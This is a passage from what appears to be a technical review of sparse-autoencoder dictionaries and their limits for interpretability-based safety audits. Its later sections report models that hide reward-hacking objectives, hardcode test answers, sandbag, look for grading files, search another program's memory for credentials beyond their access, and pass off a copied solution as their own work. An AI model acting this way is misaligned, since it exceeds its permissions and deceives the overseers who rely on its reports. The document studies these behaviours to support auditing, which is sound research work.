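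Here Bx is the part of the residual that a linear map can predict, and n(x) is the nonlinear remainder. When fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the dictionary.

A missing feature can produce a residual that is linear in the activation. Suppose activations have the form (a, b, z), and the dictionary reconstructs a and b but has no latent for z. The residual is (0, 0, z), which a matrix can copy from the activation. By contrast, a latent that wrongly outputs zero below some threshold causes an error that depends on the threshold, and no matrix can reproduce that error exactly.

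Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the linear part of the residual was smaller for wider dictionaries with the same L0, while the nonlinear remainder hardly changed. Since a wider dictionary should lack fewer features, they infer that the missing features are mostly in the linear part. They attribute the remainder mainly to errors the SAE introduces. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's residual. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the remainder left 59%. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the predicted direction but small for two parts that supposedly have different origins.

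An inspector might conclude that a small linear part means few missing features. There are two reasons why this doesn't follow:

- **The linear part may contain no features.** In the example above, z could be background noise that is present on every token. The matrix would copy it just as well, and no sparse latent could represent it.
- **A missing feature may be in the remainder.** Suppose activations have two coordinates. Half the tokens contain no feature, and nearly all the others contain one of two common features, at (1, 0) or (0, 1). One token in 400 contains a third feature, at (0.71, 0.71), which the dictionary lacks. If the two existing latents fire only above 0.8, they stay silent on that token and the residual is the whole missing feature. But any linear map that predicts it would also predict a residual on the common tokens, where there is none. The best compromise explains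 only about 1% of the residual's variance.

The second problem arises whenever the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

Engels and colleagues used simulations to test when the method works. They treated one SAE's output as the real activation, so that they knew every feature in it. They then hid some of the latents and added noise, either to the activation, to imitate a dense background, or to the reconstruction, to imitate errors by the SAE. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the method failed even without noise. The nonlinear remainder should have stayed constant as they hid more features, but it rose and then fell. They suggest that random directions lack structure that real features have. If so, the method depends on an assumption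 about the structure of the missing features.

In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues applied the same analysis to their medical dictionaries. The residual was less linear, which they took as a sign that the dictionaries had captured most of the linear structure in medical text. But the nonlinear share was higher, and it could include rare medical features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that some features become readable only after an encoder has subtracted others. If so, part of the nonlinear share would consist of features that a different encoder could find.

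Making the dictionary wider helps up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary of N latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents. A single dictionary twenty times as large would still leave 23%. The constant implies that 18.6% would remain however wide the dictionary, but it comes from extrapolating a curve, and Shi and colleagues stress that it isn't a proven limit for other methods.

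### Counting unseen features

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't caught. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch on another trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) uses this example to separate three questions that people often confuse: how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species, how many new species a collector will catch on a second trip, and how many species exist. The last is the hardest to answer because a species too rare to catch doesn't appear in the data.

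Capture-recapture tries to answer it. Suppose a biologist catches and marks $n_1$ fish in a lake, releases them, and later catches $n_2$ fish, of which m have marks. If marked fish are as common in the second catch as in the whole lake, the lake contains about

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

fish. For dictionaries, each training run is a catch and each latent a fish. Two of the Pythia-160M dictionaries described earlier had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them, or about 13,800. The formula gives about 78,000 features. **This only illustrates the method. It isn't a credible count of the model's features.**

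The same experiment shows why. With nine seeds, about 35% of each dictionary's latents, or about 11,500, had no counterpart in the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contained about 103,000 latents that appeared only once, and these alone exceed the estimated total.

The formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up in each run. Suppose a model has 20,000 features that each have a 90% chance of turning up and 200,000 that each have a 5% chance. Each dictionary would find about 28,000 features, and two dictionaries would share about 16,700. The formula would give an estimate of about 47,000 features, when the true number is 220,000. The estimate is too low because most of the shared features are the easy ones to find, which makes the merged dictionary look nearly complete.

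Chances of reappearing do vary this much, and partly predictably. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which latents are stable across seeds from six statistics of a single training run. The prediction ranks a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. An inspector could therefore group latents by predicted stability and make a separate estimate for each group, as ecologists do when some animals are harder to catch than others. This would reduce the bias but couldn't reveal features that never turn up.

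The paper also shows that the share of stable latents depends on how the dictionaries are trained. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable in dictionaries with 64 active latents per token and 56% in those with 128, but almost none were in those with 256. Capture-recapture would presumably estimate far more features from the last group, although the model is the same. The inspector should check that any such estimate stays roughly constant when the width and sparsity change before relying on it.

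### Predicting the next dictionary

It is easier to estimate how many new latents one more dictionary would add. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study the case in which each observation contains a whole set of features, as each dictionary does. If $K_1$ features have appeared in exactly one of n observations, the expected number of new features in the next is about

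$$\frac{K_1}{n}$$

For the nine dictionaries, this is 103,000 divided by 9, so a tenth would add about 11,500 new latents. This figure is also only an illustration. Ayed and colleagues show that the formula amounts to leaving out each observation in turn, counting the features found only in it, and averaging the counts. The estimate therefore assumes that the tenth dictionary resembles the first nine, with the same model, layer, width, sparsity and kind of text.

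Ayed and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error. For nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, the square root of this bound is about 3,600 latents. Nearly all of this is possible bias, because the formula estimates how many latents the ninth dictionary added to the first eight, and the tenth should add somewhat fewer. The proof assumes that each feature appears independently of the others, which can't be quite right because in a dictionary of fixed size, one feature leaves less room for others.

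Eriksson proves results that don't need this assumption. Eriksson argues that a butterfly collector should treat days, rather than individual butterflies, as independent, because species that like the same conditions turn up together. For the same reason, dictionaries are better units than latents. But the guarantees require a limit on the size of each set. In Eriksson's extreme example, one cave contains every species, so an explorer discovers all of them at once or none. This is a concern with only nine sets of 32,768 latents each.

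Longer forecasts quickly become unreliable. A standard method, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts the number of new features from r times as many further observations as

$$r\phi_1 - r^2\phi_2 + r^3\phi_3 - \dots$$

where $\phi_i$ is the number of features seen exactly i times. With nine dictionaries and r = 2, the formula multiplies the number of latents found in all nine by 512, so a small error in that number can swamp the answer. Nine dictionaries can support a forecast for up to about nine more. Other estimators go further, but they give up some accuracy or assume that rare features follow a particular pattern.

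The estimate for the next dictionary is useful because an inspector can test it by training that dictionary. It can also help the inspector decide when to stop. Ayed and colleagues suggest sampling until the predicted number of new features falls below a chosen level. The nine runs were far from such a point, with 11,500 new latents out of 32,768.

### Why the estimates go wrong for merged dictionaries

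**Splitting inflates the count.** Suppose a model has 10,000 features and two dictionaries both capture all of them, but divide half of them differently, so those latents don't match. If each dictionary still has about 10,000 latents, they share 5,000 and the estimate is 20,000, twice the true number. Song and colleagues found that different runs can fill spare capacity with different near-duplicates, which has a similar effect. The stitching test described earlier helps, because the inspector can then count only the unmatched latents that reduce the merged dictionary's error.

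**Shared blind spots lower the estimate.** If no SAE of the usual design can represent a feature, the estimate leaves it out. The problem is severe for dictionaries fine-tuned from a common base. If two dictionaries of 32,768 latents share 95% of them because of the base, capture-recapture gives a total of 32,768 / 0.95, or about 34,500 features, and the merge looks almost complete.

**Domain dictionaries sample different populations of features.** Suppose a medical and a legal dictionary, each with 32,768 latents, share 10% of them. The formula, which assumes that both dictionaries sample the same population, gives about 328,000 features. But the legal dictionary was unlikely to find most medical features, so the small overlap can't be used to estimate how many features both missed. The inspector should estimate the number of unseen features in each domain from several runs on that domain,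 then match the observed features across domains to find which are shared. Adding the domain estimates together would count shared unseen features more than once.

All of these methods also assume a fixed population to count. One would exist if the theory of atomic features that Peng and colleagues propose were correct. But if dictionaries of different sizes describe a model at different levels of detail, the total has no fixed value, though it still makes sense to ask how many new latents another run would add.

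### Concepts the model demonstrably knows

Checks with known answers avoid this problem, because the inspector decides in advance what the dictionary should contain. For example, the test on London boroughs found latents for about 60% of them. If we treat the 32 boroughs as a random sample of similar concepts, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Longer lists give more precise estimates. If a dictionary has latents for all of 300 randomly chosen drug names that the model knows, it probably lacks latents for fewer than 1% of such names.

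The result depends on how strict the judge is. Templeton and colleagues didn't count a latent as covering Richard Feynman if its explanation mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman", but they did, just barely, if it added "especially Richard Feynman". A small change in the wording of automatic explanations could therefore change the estimated coverage. It would be safer to test whether the latent fires on varied texts about Feynman and not on texts about similar physicists.

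The inspector also has to check that the model represents the concept at the layer in question. Models that play board games are useful here because the rules and the position give a list of facts the model should track. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a chess model in which the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on whether they had a latent that identified each property of the board. Linear probes trained on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries had failed to isolate. The probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on the same 6, so a missing latent for one of those concepts may reflect a limit of the model.

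High scores also need checking. At an early layer, the chess dictionaries seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, whose positions can be guessed without following the game. A medical dictionary could similarly get credit for a latent that detects the letters "-itis" rather than the concept of inflammation.

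The list itself may be incomplete. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses an estimator related to Good–Turing to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs. An inspector could prompt the model for drug names thousands of times, count the names that come up only once or twice, and use those counts to estimate how many more would appear with further prompting. If 1,800 names have appeared and the estimate is 200 more, the list contains 90% of the names. This works only for knowledge that the model outputs when prompted. Concepts that matter in an audit may not form lists, as drugs and boroughs do, and may not appear in the model's answers.

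### Artificial data with known features

With artificial activations, the experimenter knows every feature and can directly calculate the share that a dictionary finds. The results depend heavily on the data. One experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions firing much more often than others. Three of four SAE designs had enough latents for every feature and explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

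*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active in a typical sample. Many features form hierarchies, so "golden retriever", for example, can be active only if "dog" is. Some also tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

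No design recovered the features perfectly. Each latent's score measures how well its firing predicts the presence of the feature it matches best, and the best design averaged about 0.88 out of 1. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.97. SAEs that use matching pursuit, the step-by-step search described earlier, explained the most variance but identified features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fit the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and identified features less well, because they improved the reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions. If an inspector reruns a merged dictionary with such a search, a better reconstruction is therefore not a sign of better coverage.

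These scores are averages over latents, so they don't measure the share of features found. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds to the comparison an ideal dictionary that contains the 4,096 most frequent features and reports each one's strength exactly. This dictionary scores a perfect 1.0 even though it lacks the other 12,288 features, three quarters of the total.

Recovery can be much better when a dictionary has enough latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same data with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and the average score on the least frequent quarter of the features is 0.95. This is encouraging for merging, which is meant to provide more latents. However, the experimenters knew how many latents to use, and the rare features are not very rare. The rarest is present in one sample in 2,000, so it appears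 about 100,000 times in the recommended training data. The medical term from earlier sections appears once in 100,000 tokens even in clinical notes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bar because a design that fails when features are straight directions by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. A merging procedure could be tested the same way. An experimenter would assign the benchmark's artificial features to several overlapping domains, train a dictionary on each domain, merge the dictionaries, and compare the estimated number of missing features with the true number. If capture-recapture is wrong by a factor of four on this data, we shouldn't trust its estimates for a language model.

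### Holding out a domain

A third check uses real text from a domain left out of the merge. An inspector with twenty domains merges the dictionaries for nineteen, runs the merged dictionary on text from the twentieth, and compares it with that domain's own dictionary. The comparison should cover the first three measures of coverage and count the latents in the held-out dictionary that have no match in the merged one and would reduce its error if added. Repeating this for each domain shows how well the merged dictionary covers domains it wasn't built from.

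The mean can hide large differences between domains, such as the gap between UN debates and Russian text for Koriagin and colleagues' base dictionary. The inspector should therefore report the worst domain as well as the mean.

To estimate what the merged dictionary would miss on an unfamiliar subject, the inspector has to hold out related domains together, such as all of medicine. If they hold out cardiology but keep nephrology and intensive care, the dictionary will already have latents for most of the drugs and symptoms in cardiology text. Holding out only cardiology is a better way to estimate what the dictionary would miss in another medical specialty.

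The Good–Turing formula applies here as well, with domains in place of seeds. If the twenty domains average 3,000 latents found in no other domain, a new domain should add about 3,000. But this holds only if the new domain resembles the others, and inspectors don't choose domains at random. They start with those that have plenty of text and an obvious connection to the audit. Even if they did choose at random, and all twenty domains passed when held out, up to 14% of all domains could still fail, at the 95% confidence level.

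### Why a list of domains does not cover everything

Coverage can't be added up across domains, because many inputs belong to more than one. A medical negligence judgment would count towards both medicine and law. Inputs that combine two domains can also require features that neither domain needs on its own. Twenty domains form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

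Inputs differ in more than subject. The same question about a drug can come from a patient or a pharmacist, in English or Hausa, at the start of a conversation or after 50,000 tokens of code. An activation depends on all the preceding text, so a dictionary trained on short exam questions may fail on the same subject in a long conversation. Some inputs, such as random characters or a corrupted file, have no subject.

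An inspector can make the list complete by adding a category for everything else, but there is no obvious way to sample from it. Suppose the twenty domains account for 90% of a model's traffic, with each input counted in only one domain, and the merged dictionary reconstructs 95% of those inputs within the stated error. The share for all traffic is then between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on how many of the remaining inputs it reconstructs that well. The inspector could narrow this range by testing a random sample of the remaining traffic. The result would apply to the period the sample came from, and it could change as soon as people start using the model for something new.

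## What a combined inventory can support in an audit

An auditor with a merged dictionary and its coverage figures needs much less evidence to show that a model has a feature for deception than to show that it has none for sabotage. Adding features to the dictionary may do very little to support the claim about sabotage.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can go wrong |
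| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has a feature for X | A latent that fires on varied texts about X, not on similar texts without X, and reappears with other seeds | The latent detects a word or format that tends to accompany X |
| The feature affects behaviour Y | Changing the latent's strength changes Y more than changing random latents does | Duplicates remain in place, or the effect differs on other text |
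| These are all the features relevant to Y in this domain | A definition of "relevant", tests on unseen text and an estimate of what further training runs would add | Rare features hardly affect the averages |
| The model has no feature of kind Z | A search that nearly always finds features of kind Z when they exist | The auditor takes a long list for a good search |

Templeton and colleagues tested what a latent represents separately from what it does. For the first test, they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a proposed description fitted the text on which the latent fired. A high rating means that the concept is usually present when the latent fires. The latent may still fail to fire on some texts about the concept, for example because of absorption, so an auditor who wants to use it as an alarm also has to check for texts it misses.

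A claim about how a feature affects behaviour has to specify the text it was tested on and how much the feature was changed. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests) describes an episode in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers pushed the activations against this feature, the model stuck to ordinary methods. A moderate push towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, a moderate push made the misbehaviour more common and a stronger one made it less common. An auditor who only removed the feature would have missed most of this. The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so the auditor would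 need to repeat the test after an update.

To claim that a list contains every relevant feature in a domain, the auditor could define a relevant latent as one whose removal changes the model's answers by more than a stated amount. They could then keep the listed latents, set everything else to its average, and measure how much of the behaviour remains on a set of texts. If 90% remains, the list accounts for most of the behaviour on those texts, but the other 10% could include the cases the audit is about.

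The claim that a feature is absent depends on how good the search was. Suppose an auditor gives probability p to the model having a feature for sabotage, and the search would find such a feature with probability s if it existed. If the search finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability starts at 50%, a failed search with s = 95% lowers it to 5%. With s = 60%, roughly the share of London boroughs that had latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it falls only to 29%. With s = 8%, about the recovery rate on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it barely changes, falling to 48%.

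The formula doesn't include the dictionary's length, so adding a million latents for cooking would make the inventory look more thorough without changing the chance of finding a feature for sabotage.

A dictionary may also contain a good latent that the auditor fails to find. When Heindrich and colleagues chose latents using reading-comprehension questions, they missed others in the same dictionary that worked well for equations, yes/no questions and questions about celebrities. If a dictionary has a 60% chance of containing the right latent, and the auditor has a 50% chance of noticing it if it is there, s is 30%.

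### Tests with planted behaviours

An auditor can estimate how often the search finds a behaviour by having someone else plant behaviours in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. This detection rate is usually what people want to know.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. They then ran an auditing game in which four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. This is encouraging, but with one model and four teams, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, had also been a good baseline in the game, so the teams' success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

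Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language-model agent in *AuditBench* to get more precise comparisons. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hardcoding the answers to software tests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses at the behaviour was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

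| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced beginnings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model, though it did help in one case, where the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE tool, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 15 when it used prompting with forced beginnings instead.

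In another case, the tool found the evidence but the agent didn't follow up on it. For the model that hardcodes test answers, one latent's description mentioned the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A merged dictionary would make this problem worse, because the auditor would have to read many more true but unhelpful descriptions.

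The SAE tool in AuditBench used one public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, trained before the behaviours were planted, and showed only the strongest latents on 50 generic prompts, so it did not test a merged dictionary. A dictionary trained on the altered model and relevant text might do much better. Nobody seems to have run an auditing game with merged domain dictionaries.

The average success rates give an idea of realistic values for s. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, one failed search lowers it to 33% at the easier rate and 44% at the harder one.

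### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's negative results

Looking inside the model could still help where prompting fails. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to the model's inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But an SAE may not have isolated the concept the auditor needs, even when the activations contain it.

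For example, in the jailbreak experiment mentioned earlier, Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

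A linear probe on the whole activation scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could classify even the training prompts well. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. An auditor who searched the dictionary for a single latent for "harmful intent" might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent it.

Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, that the SAE may have learned those concepts badly, or that it may lack some of them. They also found SAEs useful for checking data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a latent that detected question marks was among those that best separated the two training sets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this kind of task with simple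 methods that don't use SAEs. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority. They still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling failures.

Marks disputed what the experiment tests, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes, because a classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily generalise well. Another commenter added that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE could capture the model's concept accurately and still do worse than a probe.

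These are good objections to using the experiment as a general verdict on SAEs, but they don't explain one of its other results. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, and the score on new prompts fell by 0.048 with Gemma Scope and 0.039 after fine-tuning on chat. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activation exactly, so these SAEs must have discarded relevant information.

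### Features in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use features mainly to find transcripts worth reading. For Mythos Preview, the researchers chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and looked for matching SAE features. They sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They then read the most concerning cases. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the files used to grade its work.

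The filtering is necessary because ordinary transcripts also reach the top 1% for some feature. With 100 features whose peaks were independent, 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). A merged dictionary with thousands of safety-related features would flag nearly every transcript. The auditor would need stricter thresholds or more filtering, and either could discard real cases.

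By June, the main tools for investigating transcripts had changed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 relies mostly on probes and natural language autoencoders. In these autoencoders, one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can include invented details, so Anthropic doesn't treat them as reliable readings of the model's thoughts.

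With these tools, the researchers studied grader awareness, in which the model represents that something will grade its work. They sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript and found that grader awareness was common in some training environments, although the model almost never mentioned it. Probes made from contrasting prompts gave consistent results. Pushing the activations away from these directions made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls and lowered its reward for behaviour.

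The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and couldn't. They suggest that the SAEs either lacked the relevant features or had them under inadequate descriptions, probably because grader awareness is a "complex, compositional concept". Training SAEs on more targeted text might help, which is also the idea behind domain dictionaries. Although the experiments used a different version of the model from the one released, auditors would clearly have been wrong to infer from these SAEs that the model lacked a representation of grader awareness, and that representation affected its behaviour.

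Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places its analysis of model internals under the heading of the alignment assessment's reliability. It also has a section on possible blind spots in the automated behavioural audit. Its summary reports that monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), which does not rule out instances that monitoring missed.

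None of these uses requires a complete dictionary, and the laboratories don't claim to have one. Templeton and colleagues list incompleteness among their work's main limitations. Smith and colleagues write that current SAEs are far from capturing a true set of concepts, if one exists. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely (see the first section).

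### Behaviour that no single domain shows

Even a complete list of features wouldn't include everything the model does with them. Suppose an auditor has dictionaries for chemistry, logistics and persuasion. Latent A fires on household products that react dangerously, B on dividing an order among suppliers, and C on reassuring a hesitant seller. All three are common in harmless text. Let a, b and c be their strengths, each 0 or 1, and suppose that a later part of the model starts writing a harmful plan with strength

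$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$$

On chemistry text, only A fires and y is 0. Removing A changes nothing, so the auditor records it as harmless, and does the same for B and C in their own domains. y is still 0 when two of the three fire. It rises to 1 only when all three fire, and removing any one of them then brings it back to 0. The three effects add up to 3, although y was only 1. Adding up the effects in an inventory can therefore underestimate the risk on ordinary text and overestimate it on text that spans the domains.

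In this example, the dictionaries could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give no warning, because the harmful step happens in the later layers and not in a latent that the dictionaries are missing. If the model instead has a separate feature for the whole plan, which the domain dictionaries lack, that feature might leave a large residual on text that spans the domains. The auditor could look for that residual and train another dictionary on such text.

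The three latents may never fire on the same token, in which case their co-activation would be zero. But a user could ask about chemistry in one message and persuasion an hour later, and the model's attention layers could combine the two. An auditor should therefore record which latents fire anywhere in a conversation, and remove them throughout the conversation when testing their joint effect. Even this won't work if a user splits the plan across several conversations.

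Testing every combination is impractical. With 5,000 latents in each of three domains, there are 125 billion ways to choose one from each, and testing them all at one per second would take about 4,000 years. Waiting for a combination to turn up won't help much either. If each latent fires independently in one conversation in a thousand, all three will fire together in one conversation in a billion. It is more practical to write tasks that span the domains, look for harmful plans in the model's output, and then identify which latents contributed.

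An inventory also leaves out the connections through which a latent affects the model. In its May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic reports preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Two latents with equally good descriptions can therefore differ greatly in their effects. For each latent an audit depends on, the record should include the later features or outputs it influences and the text on which the auditor tested that influence.

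The evidence that real models assemble harmful plans in this way is indirect. The closest case is grader awareness, which Anthropic suspects the SAEs missed because it is compositional. Harmful intent is a weaker case, because it took about 20 latents to do what no single latent could.

### Full enumeration or targeted investigation?

Some researchers hoped SAEs would lead to what Marks calls "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the model's computation. The best argument for this aim is that auditors can only target problems they have thought of. If a model might conceal its goals, the dangerous feature could be one nobody knew to look for, which would undermine any claim that the model will *never* do something.

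Marks doubts that an exhaustive account is worth much more than an approximate one, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. Marks roughly estimates that only about 35% of the value comes from finding unanticipated problems. Most of the value comes from checking how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what people want to hear may give the same answers to every question people can check. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, because developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

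*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also favours choosing important problems and working on them directly. Its motivating example is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. This work required a way to reduce one kind of representation but did not require a list of all the model's representations.

A broad but incomplete set of targeted tools can also catch some problems that nobody listed. In the June system card, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from the project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. However, the problems the tools catch don't show how many they missed.

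Targeted investigation seems the better aim for now. It can support claims that a feature exists and affects behaviour, and auditors can measure how often it fails by testing it on planted behaviours. Full enumeration would be valuable, but neither approach is enough to support a claim that a model never does something. The chemistry example shows that even with every feature listed, the auditor would still have to work out how the features combine.

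### A worked audit statement

The following audit is invented. It asks whether a model will help someone assemble a harmful plan from chemistry, logistics and persuasion.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Model and layer | Version 3.1; residual stream after layer 24 of 48 |
| Domains | Chemistry abstracts and safety sheets; shipping manuals and order records; sales scripts and speeches; all in English |
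| Dictionaries | One base with 65,536 latents; one addition of 8,192 latents per domain; four more seeds per domain to check stability |
| Merge rule | Complete-link clustering; layer error of at most 0.25 on 5,000 documents that span the domains |
| Ablation test of merges | 312 of 400 randomly chosen merges passed (78%; 95% interval 74–82%), out of 1,200 |
| Explained variance on unseen text | Chemistry 0.81; logistics 0.84; persuasion 0.76; text that spans the domains 0.69 |
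| Known concepts with a latent, of 300 per domain | Chemistry 82%; logistics 88%; persuasion 61% |
| New latents expected from one more seed | Chemistry 1,100; logistics 900; persuasion 2,400 |
| Planted plans found | 9 of 20 (95% interval 23–68%); one false alarm in 20 unaltered copies |
| Known gaps | Other languages and layers; conversations over 8,000 tokens; plans divided among conversations |

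The auditor separated the 88 merges that failed. About 176 of the 800 untested merges would probably fail too, so any count of distinct features from this dictionary is approximate. For the main finding, the auditor went back to the original latents and tested them without relying on a merge. The evidence permits a statement like this:

> At layer 24 of version 3.1, we found a latent that fires mainly on text about evading purchase limits. Removing it reduced the share of answers that suggested this from 12% to 4% on 500 test questions, while removing random latents of similar strength had little effect. We also searched 2,000 conversations that span chemistry, logistics and persuasion for signs of a harmful plan, and found none. The same search found 9 of 20 plans colleagues had planted in copies of the model. Our dictionary explains 69% of the variance on such text and lacks latents for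 many persuasion concepts that the model represents. We did not test other languages, other layers, longer conversations or plans split across conversations. These results do not show that the model would never assemble such a plan, or that we have found every feature it might use.

If a reader put the chance of such a plan at 10% before the audit, the failed search should lower it to about 6%, with a range of 4% to 8% because the detection rate is uncertain. This assumes that a real plan would be as easy to find as a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in training, in which case the chance would fall by less.
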